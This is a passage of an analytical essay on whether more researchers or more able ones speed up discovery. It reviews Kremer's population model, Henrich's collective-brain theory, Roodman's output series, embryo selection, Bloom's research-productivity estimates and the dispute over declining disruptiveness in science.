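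Bostrom writes that a collective can improve by gaining members, having better members or organising them better. He notes that the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so humanity today might almost count as a collective superintelligence by the standards of that time. Language, writing and printing raised collective intelligence further. These gains make the 2025 story's claim of rising collective intelligence easy to believe but also weak, since population growth alone could satisfy it.

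Bostrom thought that a superintelligence of any of the three kinds could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. That may be right, but a feedback loop also depends on how much time and effort this takes.

### Can many ordinary minds replace an exceptional one?

For some problems, many ordinary researchers can match an exceptional one. Suppose an exceptional researcher has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem within a year, and an ordinary researcher has a 1 per cent chance. If ordinary researchers work independently and everyone can recognise a correct solution, 69 of them have the same chance as the exceptional researcher, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance.

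Both conditions are hard to meet. Researchers with the same training may all try the same approach, in which case the three-hundredth researcher adds very little. Recognising a solution can also take nearly as much ability as finding it. And if a problem requires somebody to hold more ideas in mind at once than an ordinary researcher can, adding more ordinary researchers does not make a solution any more likely.

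Dividing such a problem among several people may help. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage of groups to their greater resources: they take in, remember and process more information and have more ways to act. But these resources are spread across separate minds, which have to coordinate and cooperate. Five people form ten pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 50 people form 1,225.

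The experiments on small groups cannot establish how much a group's performance depends on its most able member. In Woolley's studies, the intelligence of the best member was only weakly correlated with the group's score, but the groups were small, the tasks were mostly simple and the researchers did not select members for exceptional ability. Blanchard's pairs scored 70 per cent on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, compared with an average of 48 per cent for the two partners working alone. But a pair could beat that average just by adopting the better partner's answers.

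Bostrom also imagined a planet with a million times the present population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, the planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and he expected new ideas to appear very quickly. The example is a good argument that numbers matter, but it does not show that ordinary minds can replace exceptional ones, because the planet has more of both. Whether larger populations have innovated faster is a separate, historical question.

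### A loop that only appears closed

Glenn's summary of the 2025 story attributes rising collective intelligence to nutrition, education and the TEF protocol. These might improve individual brains, bring more people into research and spread information. An analyst would measure each effect differently, and a gain in one need not produce a gain in the others.

Suppose one study shows that supplements raise people's test scores, another shows that countries with more researchers make more discoveries, and a third shows that some of those discoveries lead to better supplements. A writer who uses "collective intelligence" for both test scores and the number of researchers can arrange these findings in a loop: supplements raise collective intelligence, which produces discoveries, which improve supplements. Even if all three studies are correct, the loop is incomplete, because the term changes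 meaning between the first two steps and none of the studies shows that people with higher test scores become researchers or make more discoveries.

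## Whether more or smarter people speed up discovery

Before machines could do research, a society could add to its research effort by having more people or more able ones. The argument that more people speed up discovery relies on thousands of years of population history, most of it badly recorded. Researchers who study ability have better records, but these mostly follow a few thousand unusually gifted people. The known methods of raising ability have small or unproven effects.

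### Kremer's model of population and ideas

Unlike a plough, a method of ploughing can serve any number of farmers at once. Inventing the method takes the same effort whether ten people adopt it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this reasoning with Thomas Malthus's idea that technology limits how many people the land can feed.

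In the model, output depends on technology (A) and population (p), and the amount of land never changes. Extra farmers on the same land add less and less, so population enters with a power, a, that is below one:

output = A × p^a, so output per person = A ÷ p^(1−a)

When output per person is above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows. When it is below subsistence, the population shrinks. The population therefore settles at the level where output per person equals subsistence:

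p = (A ÷ subsistence)^(1/(1−a))

The quantity 1−a is land's share of output, which Kremer generously estimates at about one-third. The power is then three, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people.

The last assumption concerns research. If each person contributes the same amount, g, to the growth of technology, then technology grows at the rate g × p. Because population follows the cube of technology, it grows three times as fast:

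growth rate of population = 3 × g × p

The population growth rate rises with the size of the population, so growth is faster than exponential. Kremer's main estimate from historical data is that each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to annual population growth. On that estimate, going from one billion people to two would take about 95 years, from two to four about 48, and from four to eight about 24. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into about 191 years. This is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

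The loop strength in this model is four. Existing technology has a direct elasticity of one, because Kremer assumes that it helps inventors as much as it helps farmers. Population contributes the other three, because 1 per cent better technology supports 3 per cent more people, who produce 3 per cent more ideas. Kremer also considers a version in which existing technology does not help inventors at all. The loop strength then falls to three, and growth still accelerates.

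Kremer argues that the pace of discovery depends on the number of people who share ideas, which may differ from a country's population. Populous but poor countries, such as China and India when he was writing, are therefore not necessarily counterexamples. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but used inventions from all over the world. He accepts that poor people may have less chance to invent, but calculates that extra people would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income.

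### Two tests of the model

Kremer compared the world's population with its growth rate over 37 periods, beginning a million years ago, and found that larger populations grew faster. Growth averaged 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, and about 2 per cent in the 1960s.

Growth since the Second World War counts against another explanation of the same pattern, that technology speeds up its own growth and the number of people makes no difference. This would require technology to have a direct elasticity of about four, so each doubling of its level would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the war, but its growth rate did not rise by anything like that much.

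The second test compares regions that had almost no contact with each other after melting ice raised the seas around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, so the larger regions had more potential inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus's first voyages, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology should have been.

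| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Way of life and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced technology of the five |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without either |
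| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after isolation |

Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. Including Flinders Island makes the chance 1 in 120.

These odds overstate the evidence because they treat every other order as equally likely. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, so it could pull ahead for reasons unrelated to its number of inventors. The model also predicts the order better than the population densities themselves. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it gave roughly the right density for Australia but less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. It also needed a population effect about six times as strong as the one he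 had found in the world data. He suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality explain part of the gap.

### The collective brain and the Tasmanian case

Kremer counts inventors as though each worked alone. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that innovation comes less from a talented few than from many people learning from each other, through lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. How fast a society innovates then depends on how well connected its members are, how accurately they copy each other and how much they differ.

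Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already shown how such a group could lose skills by shrinking. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, for instance the best maker of nets. Most learners fall short, and the typical shortfall is s. But learners vary, by an amount v, and a few end up better than the person they copied. In a larger group, the luckiest learner is likely to be better. If N people learn from each other, then:

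change in average skill per generation = v × (ln N + 0.58) − s

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the shortfall is five times the variation, skill improves in groups of more than about 83 people and declines in smaller ones. For a harder skill, with a shortfall of seven times the variation, the threshold is about 615 people. A group of 300 that lost contact with its neighbours would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second.

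Population has a much weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Each doubling of the group adds a fixed amount to the rate of improvement, whereas in Kremer's model each doubling of the population doubles the growth rate. A reader could accept all of Henrich's claims about small groups and still doubt that billions of extra people would accelerate science.

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians had lost some of their technology. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one in layers about 7,000 years old to fifteen to one in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about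 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared by about 3,800 years ago, although some of the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the example and the model. Bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that a group that has lost its best craftsmen can make up for it by practising more. They found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology,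 such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported an effect of population size.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that several of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who exchanges knowledge, so a small band that regularly meets its neighbours belongs to a much larger population than a census of the band would show. They add that learning mostly from parents slows the process but does not change the threshold, provided people sometimes copy the most skilled. They do not defend the Tasmanian evidence in this reply, but leave it to a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it.

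Their point about connections is good, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can seldom tell how often ancient groups met. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, but their results conflict. Henrich and his co-authors cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants, and flight distances improved over successive generations only when each person saw the work of one. Those who saw the work of more people had better planes available to copy, but the number of planes may have overloaded their memory.

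### The long record of world output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for acceleration in the total value of world output. His series, in 1990 dollars, starts in 10,000 BC with four million people each producing $400 worth of goods a year, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends at $74 trillion in 2019, and the last doubling took only 19 years.

Roodman fitted an equation in which the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy. It includes random shocks, so a disaster like the Black Death could delay everything that followed. The best fit implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. He does not expect this to happen, but takes it as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. He also shows that output explodes and then collapses in a similar model where growth uses up natural resources.

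To check the fit, Roodman repeatedly used the data up to one date to simulate the path to the next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, while all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. The industrial era therefore began more suddenly than a smooth acceleration would suggest, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

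The ancient figures are a bigger problem. Estimates of early output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a constant, because most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence. So Roodman's fit is not independent of Kremer's, and both depend on guesses about how many people were alive.

Much of Kremer's population data comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that most of its national figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 per cent of countries the same total growth between the years 1 and 1000. They preferred one figure for world population partly because it fitted the exponential curve they expected. As Kremer himself had pointed out, such guesses make exponential growth look more likely and so bias the data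 against his hypothesis. But McEvedy and Jones also estimated a place's population from what they thought its economy could support, so using their figures to measure technological progress is partly circular.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

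An error in one estimate could account for the early acceleration in Kremer's population table. The table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rises from 0.037 per cent in the first interval to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent.

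Commenters on Garfinkel's essay defended the idea of a longer acceleration in growth. One accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are too noisy to use, but objected that a model of separate exponential eras still fits badly after 1500, even though it has more adjustable parameters and so should fit better. Another pointed out that the growth rate need not rise in proportion to the size of the economy, as it does in Kremer's model, to produce a singularity. It is enough for the growth rate to rise with any positive power of output, as long as that relationship lasts. This commenter estimated the power at 0.55 for world output, which means that doubling the economy would raise its growth rate by about 46 per cent.

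The acceleration of growth after 1500 is well established, and Kremer's model predicts it. But many other things changed in those centuries, including trade, education and the organisation of science, so we cannot tell from the historical record how much of the acceleration came from having more people. Nobody knows whether growth was already accelerating long before 1500.

### Why the loop broke

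World population took about 45 years to grow from two billion to four billion, close to the 48 years that Kremer's estimate implies. By that estimate, the next doubling should have taken about 24 years, but it took 48, with the population reaching eight billion in 2022. According to Roodman, the annual growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote.

Kremer's fuller model includes such a slowdown. There is a limit to how fast people can raise children, so once technology grows quickly enough, population cannot keep up and income per person rises. Higher income lets more children survive among very poor people, but it goes with smaller families among richer people. Kremer lists several possible reasons for the smaller families: parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, women have more to gain from paid work, and parents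 have more education. Technology then keeps improving, but population no longer grows as fast as it did.

This demographic transition greatly weakens the loop. Kremer calculates that, under modern conditions, a 1 per cent larger population raises the output of new technology by 1.2 per cent, and 1 per cent more existing technology raises it by 0.4 per cent. When 1 per cent better technology also supports 3 per cent more people, the loop strength is 0.4 + (3 × 1.2), or 4. When population stops responding to technology, only the direct effect of 0.4 remains, well below the threshold of one. If richer societies have so few children that their populations shrink, technology's effect through population becomes negative and the loop is weaker still.

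Growth can then continue at a steady rate only if something outside the loop keeps adding researchers. On Kremer's modern figures, population growth of 1 per cent a year supports technological growth of 2 per cent. Ord makes the same point about a related model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a constant population cannot sustain even exponential growth. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the feedback and its later interruption explain why world growth accelerated over 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the last 150 years.

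The teaching software in the 2025 story partly avoids the problem by bringing more of the existing population into research. There is plenty of room to do this because researchers are a small minority almost everywhere. But the share of people doing research cannot rise indefinitely, and moving people into research leaves fewer to do everything else. Unless machines do the work of the missing researchers, human science will eventually have to rely on raising people's ability.

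### Talent and scientific output

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé studied how much ability matters at the top of mathematics. They followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school pupils with a maximum score of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5 per cent more citations. Over ten points, that compounds to about 29 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations. Agarwal and Gaulé also calculated that a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department.

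They found that opportunity mattered as well. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent less than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. The publication gap is as large as that associated with a difference of about 16 points in the contest.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, covers a wider range of careers. It identified gifted children aged about 12 or 13 by giving them the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for pupils several years older, and has followed several thousand of them for decades. Even within the top 1 per cent, children with higher scores were more likely to earn doctorates, register patents and publish research. In a 2008 analysis of the study, Park, Lubinski and Benbow found that mathematics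 scores still predicted patents and scientific publications among people with the same level of degree. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. By age 38, 44 per cent held doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans.

These studies are good evidence that early test scores predict later achievement, but weaker evidence that raising someone's score would make that person more productive. The studies were not randomized experiments, and a high score can also reflect interest, practice, good teachers or ambitious parents. Identifying a child as gifted may itself lead to special courses, scholarships and places at better universities.

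The figures for individuals may also overstate how much science as a whole gains from ability. If the more able of two candidates gets a university's only post, that person's whole career counts as a success for ability, but science gains only the difference between that career and the one the other candidate would have had. This matters more in fields that mainly need more laboratories and money than in mathematics, where an exceptional person may solve a problem that others could not.

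### Embryo selection

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how far parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing between embryos. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each, add up the small effects of many genetic variants and estimate which embryo would grow into the person with the highest IQ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

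| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of embryos adds less than the one before. To get much larger gains, Shulman and Bostrom considered making eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, using these to produce new embryos, and repeating the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. They thought that ten rounds might add as much as 130 IQ points. Scientists had bred mice from eggs made this way but had not done the same with humans, and a gain of 130 points is so far outside the known human range that nobody can say what the resulting score would mean.

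The gains in the table are possible only if geneticists know nearly all the relevant genetic effects, and they do not. Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that using the predictors then available to choose the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 points, roughly a fifth of Shulman and Bostrom's figure. Predictors have improved since, and the *Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, was offering couples an expected gain of more than six points. That figure is a forecast from genetic data, and any children born as a result are still too young to show whether they will make better scientists. Predictors built mainly on data from people of European ancestry also work less well for everybody else.

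### Cognition-enhancing drugs

Drugs would act much faster than selection. Roberts and colleagues pooled experiments on healthy adults in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020). Modafinil, a treatment for sleep disorders, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, which would equal about two points on an IQ scale. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21, or about three points. They found no reliable overall benefit from d-amphetamine. The conversion to IQ points is generous because the experiments measured attention, memory and similar skills shortly after a dose.

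Harder problems may give a different result. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers one of these three drugs or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. People on the drugs tried harder but made worse choices about which items to move. The experiment was small and used single doses, but its task is closer to research than a reaction-time test is. The result gives no reason to think such drugs would speed up discovery.

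### How large the effects are

A small change in average ability can have a large effect on the number of people at the top of the range. Suppose that IQ follows a bell curve and that a field depends on people with scores above 145, about 1 person in 740. If every child gained 2.5 points, there would be 1.7 times as many such people. A gain of 11.5 points would produce about 9.5 times as many.

However, few parents use in vitro fertilisation. If 3 per cent of children gained 2.5 IQ points each, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 2 per cent, as much as it would from two years of population growth at 1 per cent a year. If those children gained the full 11.5 points, the number would rise by about 25 per cent, but only once unless the technique kept improving or more parents used it.

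Drugs give a smaller and less certain benefit, and there is little sign that improvements in them build on each other. Population growth had by far the largest effect over the long run, since the world has about 2,000 times as many people as in 10,000 BC, but technology no longer increases the population as it once did. Of the remaining options, giving talented people in poor countries the chances that others already have looks the most promising. The Olympiad results suggest that this could greatly increase research without raising anyone's intelligence.

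## How much more effort each discovery takes

Recruiting more researchers, or making them more able, speeds up science only to the extent that extra effort yields extra progress. Economists usually describe this link with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount of technology researchers add each year, and L is research effort. The constant δ converts effort into units of technology.

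The power λ is the elasticity of new technology to research effort. It falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work.

β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing by a constant percentage. If β is one, they add the same amount every year, which is a falling percentage of a growing total. Above one, even the yearly amount shrinks. In the rule for loop strength, the direct elasticity of new progress to existing technology is 1−β.

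Jones introduced β because the facts contradicted an influential 1990 model by Paul Romer, in which β is zero and the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of researchers. The number of researchers in the United States had multiplied over the twentieth century, but the economy grew no faster. In Jones's version, if research effort grows by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by λ × n ÷ β per cent a year. With λ at one and β at two, if the research workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology eventually grows by 2 per cent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technological growth fades towards zero.

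### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much research it took to keep progress going. They roughly estimated the number of full-time researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wages of highly educated workers. They then calculated research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the researchers were trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers.

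Moore's law is a well-known example of rising research effort. From the early 1970s, transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Four decades later, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

| Case | Measure of progress | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | β |
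|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Output per unit of labour and capital | 23 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | Transistor density | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969 to 2009 | Yield per acre | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| New drugs, 1970 to 2015 | Drugs approved in the US | 9 | 5 | No estimate |

The corn figures include only research on improving the seed. Adding research on protecting the crop lowers β to 4.5, so the estimate depends heavily on which research is included.

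Bloom and his co-authors also compared medical research with the years of life saved by better survival rates. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Earlier diagnosis and less smoking can also improve survival, but their effects would have to be very large to reverse the trend.

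Research productivity also fell within firms, which can move to new products when the old ones offer few improvements. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who found a similar decline outside the United States.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. For chips, this is 6.8 per cent a year divided by 35 per cent, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year while technology improved by less than 2 per cent, so β is much larger. If research effort stayed constant, each doubling of chip density would take about 15 per cent longer than the one before, while each doubling of the economy's productivity would take more than eight times as long as the one before.

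This gap arises mostly because the two measures of progress rise at different rates, since research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in both cases. A chip with twice as many transistors is seldom twice as useful. If progress were measured by usefulness, and usefulness grew by 3.5 per cent a year rather than the 35 per cent seen in transistor counts, the same fall in research productivity would give a β of about 1.9. A forecaster who applies the chip figure to science in general is therefore assuming that science in general progresses as fast as transistor counts grow.

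The estimates also assume that λ is one. If it were 0.5, the same records would give a β of 0.1 for chips and about 1.8 for the economy. More duplication of work and a faster rise in difficulty can both explain why progress does not speed up as the number of researchers grows, and these records alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Longer training and fewer easy finds

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that discoveries take more effort because each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field and working in teams. In American patent records, the age at which inventors made their first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17 per cent per decade.

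The alternative explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, illustrated this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random value and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with a limited amount of effort. On average, the first contributes 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

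Chollet concluded that the value of each researcher's work falls exponentially, but these figures fall by 61 per cent and then by 21 per cent, not by the constant percentage that an exponential fall requires. The simulation also could only have shown falling returns, because the pool of discoveries is finite and nobody can add to it. Chollet recognised that new fields enlarge the pool in real life, but he assumed that new fields run out in the same way.

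Rapid progress in a young field fits both explanations, because there is little to learn and many easy finds remain. To tell them apart, we can imagine a researcher who could learn a whole field overnight. If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, this person would make discoveries about as easily as the field's founders did. If the main problem is that the easy finds are gone, even complete knowledge would not help much. For example, a chip engineer who knew everything in the field would still need more precise machines to make a smaller transistor.

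Benjamin Jones's figures are direct evidence of the burden of knowledge, but they also suggest that it is too small to explain the chip record. On his figures, over the 43 years of that record, inventors would have started about 2.6 years later, losing perhaps 6 per cent of a 40-year career, and teams would have roughly doubled in size. Together these changes would about double the effort behind each patent, whereas the effort behind each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold. The comparison is rough, because the patent figures cover every industry and narrow training may also make each invention less valuable. Even so, much of the rise seems to need another explanation, such as the loss of easy finds. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* recommends that researchers check other causes before they conclude anything about ideas.

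### Price's limit

If discoveries keep getting harder, steady progress needs ever more researchers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that their number could not keep rising indefinitely. Science had grown exponentially for centuries, much faster than the population, and another century of that growth would have produced more scientists than people. Price therefore expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off.

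According to historical figures that Chollet cites, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, doubling about every 15 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, puts the current growth of global research effort at less than 5 per cent a year.

Price's argument is simple arithmetic but does not give a date. Suppose one person in a thousand does research, the population is constant, and the number of researchers grows by 4.3 per cent a year, the average rate behind the American figures in the table. Everybody would be a researcher after about 160 years. Growth would have to slow long before that, and under Jones's equation technological progress would slow with it, unless machines took over the research.

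### The dispute over disruptive science

Some researchers have looked for a slowdown in the character of discoveries. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors less relevant, so that later authors cite it without citing the works it was built on:

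CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Over a fixed period, usually five years, F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The average index fell steeply after 1945.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed most of this fall to bad records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must be zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of one as soon as anybody cites it. Such records became rarer over time as databases improved. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original charts, although they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed the scores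 of one, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They also checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had some.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database than theirs for much of this work. The critics' database had three times the share of papers without references and included editorials, obituaries and 456 "For Dummies" guides. The original database contained 48 of the 100 papers in the critics' sample and had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. With all papers that lacked references removed from the critics' data, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

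The decline looks larger in percentiles than on the index. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change moves a paper past many others. On Park and colleagues' figures, a rise of 0.082 on the index, which runs from minus one to one, would take a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. A decline probably remains after the corrections, especially for patents, but it is smaller than in the original charts.

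Researchers also dispute whether the index measures innovation. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects to building an index on intuition and then basing policy on it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey, includes a study of more than six million patents in which the citation index fell steadily but a measure based on the patents' wording rose and fell with the economy. The difference matters because citation habits can change without any change in the discoveries.

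Even a true decline in average disruptiveness would not show that science as a whole was slowing. In the 2023 paper, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of works rose sharply. This fits Bloom's finding that more effort produces about the same progress, but is weaker evidence for it.

### Ideas or growth?

Bloom's figures for the whole economy relate research directly to productivity growth. A fall in the ratio of growth to research could mean that researchers have fewer good ideas, or that the economy gets less growth out of the ideas it has. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated these two explanations by linking patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021.

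One study found that patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. Earlier economists had reported a fall, which also appears in the new data when only publicly traded companies are counted. But those companies account for a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers now file fewer than a third of all patents. Within firms, the elasticity of patents to R&D spending also rose, from 0.26 to 0.48, although the extra spending did not necessarily cause the extra patents.

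Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to increase their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. The part of growth that neither patents nor employment could explain declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from other firms' ideas, and they list regulation and market structure among other influences on growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas have become harder to sell.

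If they are right, adding researchers will do less for growth than Bloom's results imply, because something that comes after discovery is limiting growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this argument to the hope that AI will do the work of many new researchers. Goldschlag, who co-wrote the study, works for that group.

Patents are a debatable measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and many patents are worthless. Fort and her co-authors partly address this by counting citations from other firms and by identifying breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures also rose relative to R&D spending, although the number of breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period and then dropped sharply.

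The two studies also define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by research spending. Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage growth in technology by research effort, so their measure falls as technology grows if each researcher keeps producing the same number of equally useful ideas a year. In Jones's equation with λ at one, new ideas per researcher rise whenever β is below one. The patent results, taken at face value, therefore conflict with the β estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy but not with the estimate of 0.2 for chips. They also don't explain away the chip and corn results, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density and crop yields directly, without relying on sales or economic growth.

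Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Fort and colleagues, offer another reason for falling research productivity. People differ in their talent for research, so as the profession expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it and average talent falls. This decline would end once the share of people in research stopped rising. In the 2025 story, teaching software that recruits pupils into laboratories would also lower the average if the most talented people were already there.

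### Is progress linear?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the increasing effort that discoveries take to argue against an intelligence explosion. He described science as a system that already improves itself, because it produces computers and the internet, which help scientists produce more science. But he argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades, while the resources going into science grew exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI to run into the same difficulty, because when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

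This claim needs a measure of progress. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet rejects counts of papers and patents because they mainly reflect how many people work in science. He prefers to add up the significance of the discoveries made in each period. He cites a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in which experts judged major discoveries from different decades. By his account, the results were flat across the decades in every field.

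The survey covers only part of what he wants to measure. It compared discoveries that had won Nobel Prizes, and the committees award roughly the same number of prizes every year. A flat result suggests that the best few discoveries have not become more important, but it cannot show whether scientists now make more discoveries of that standard than they used to.

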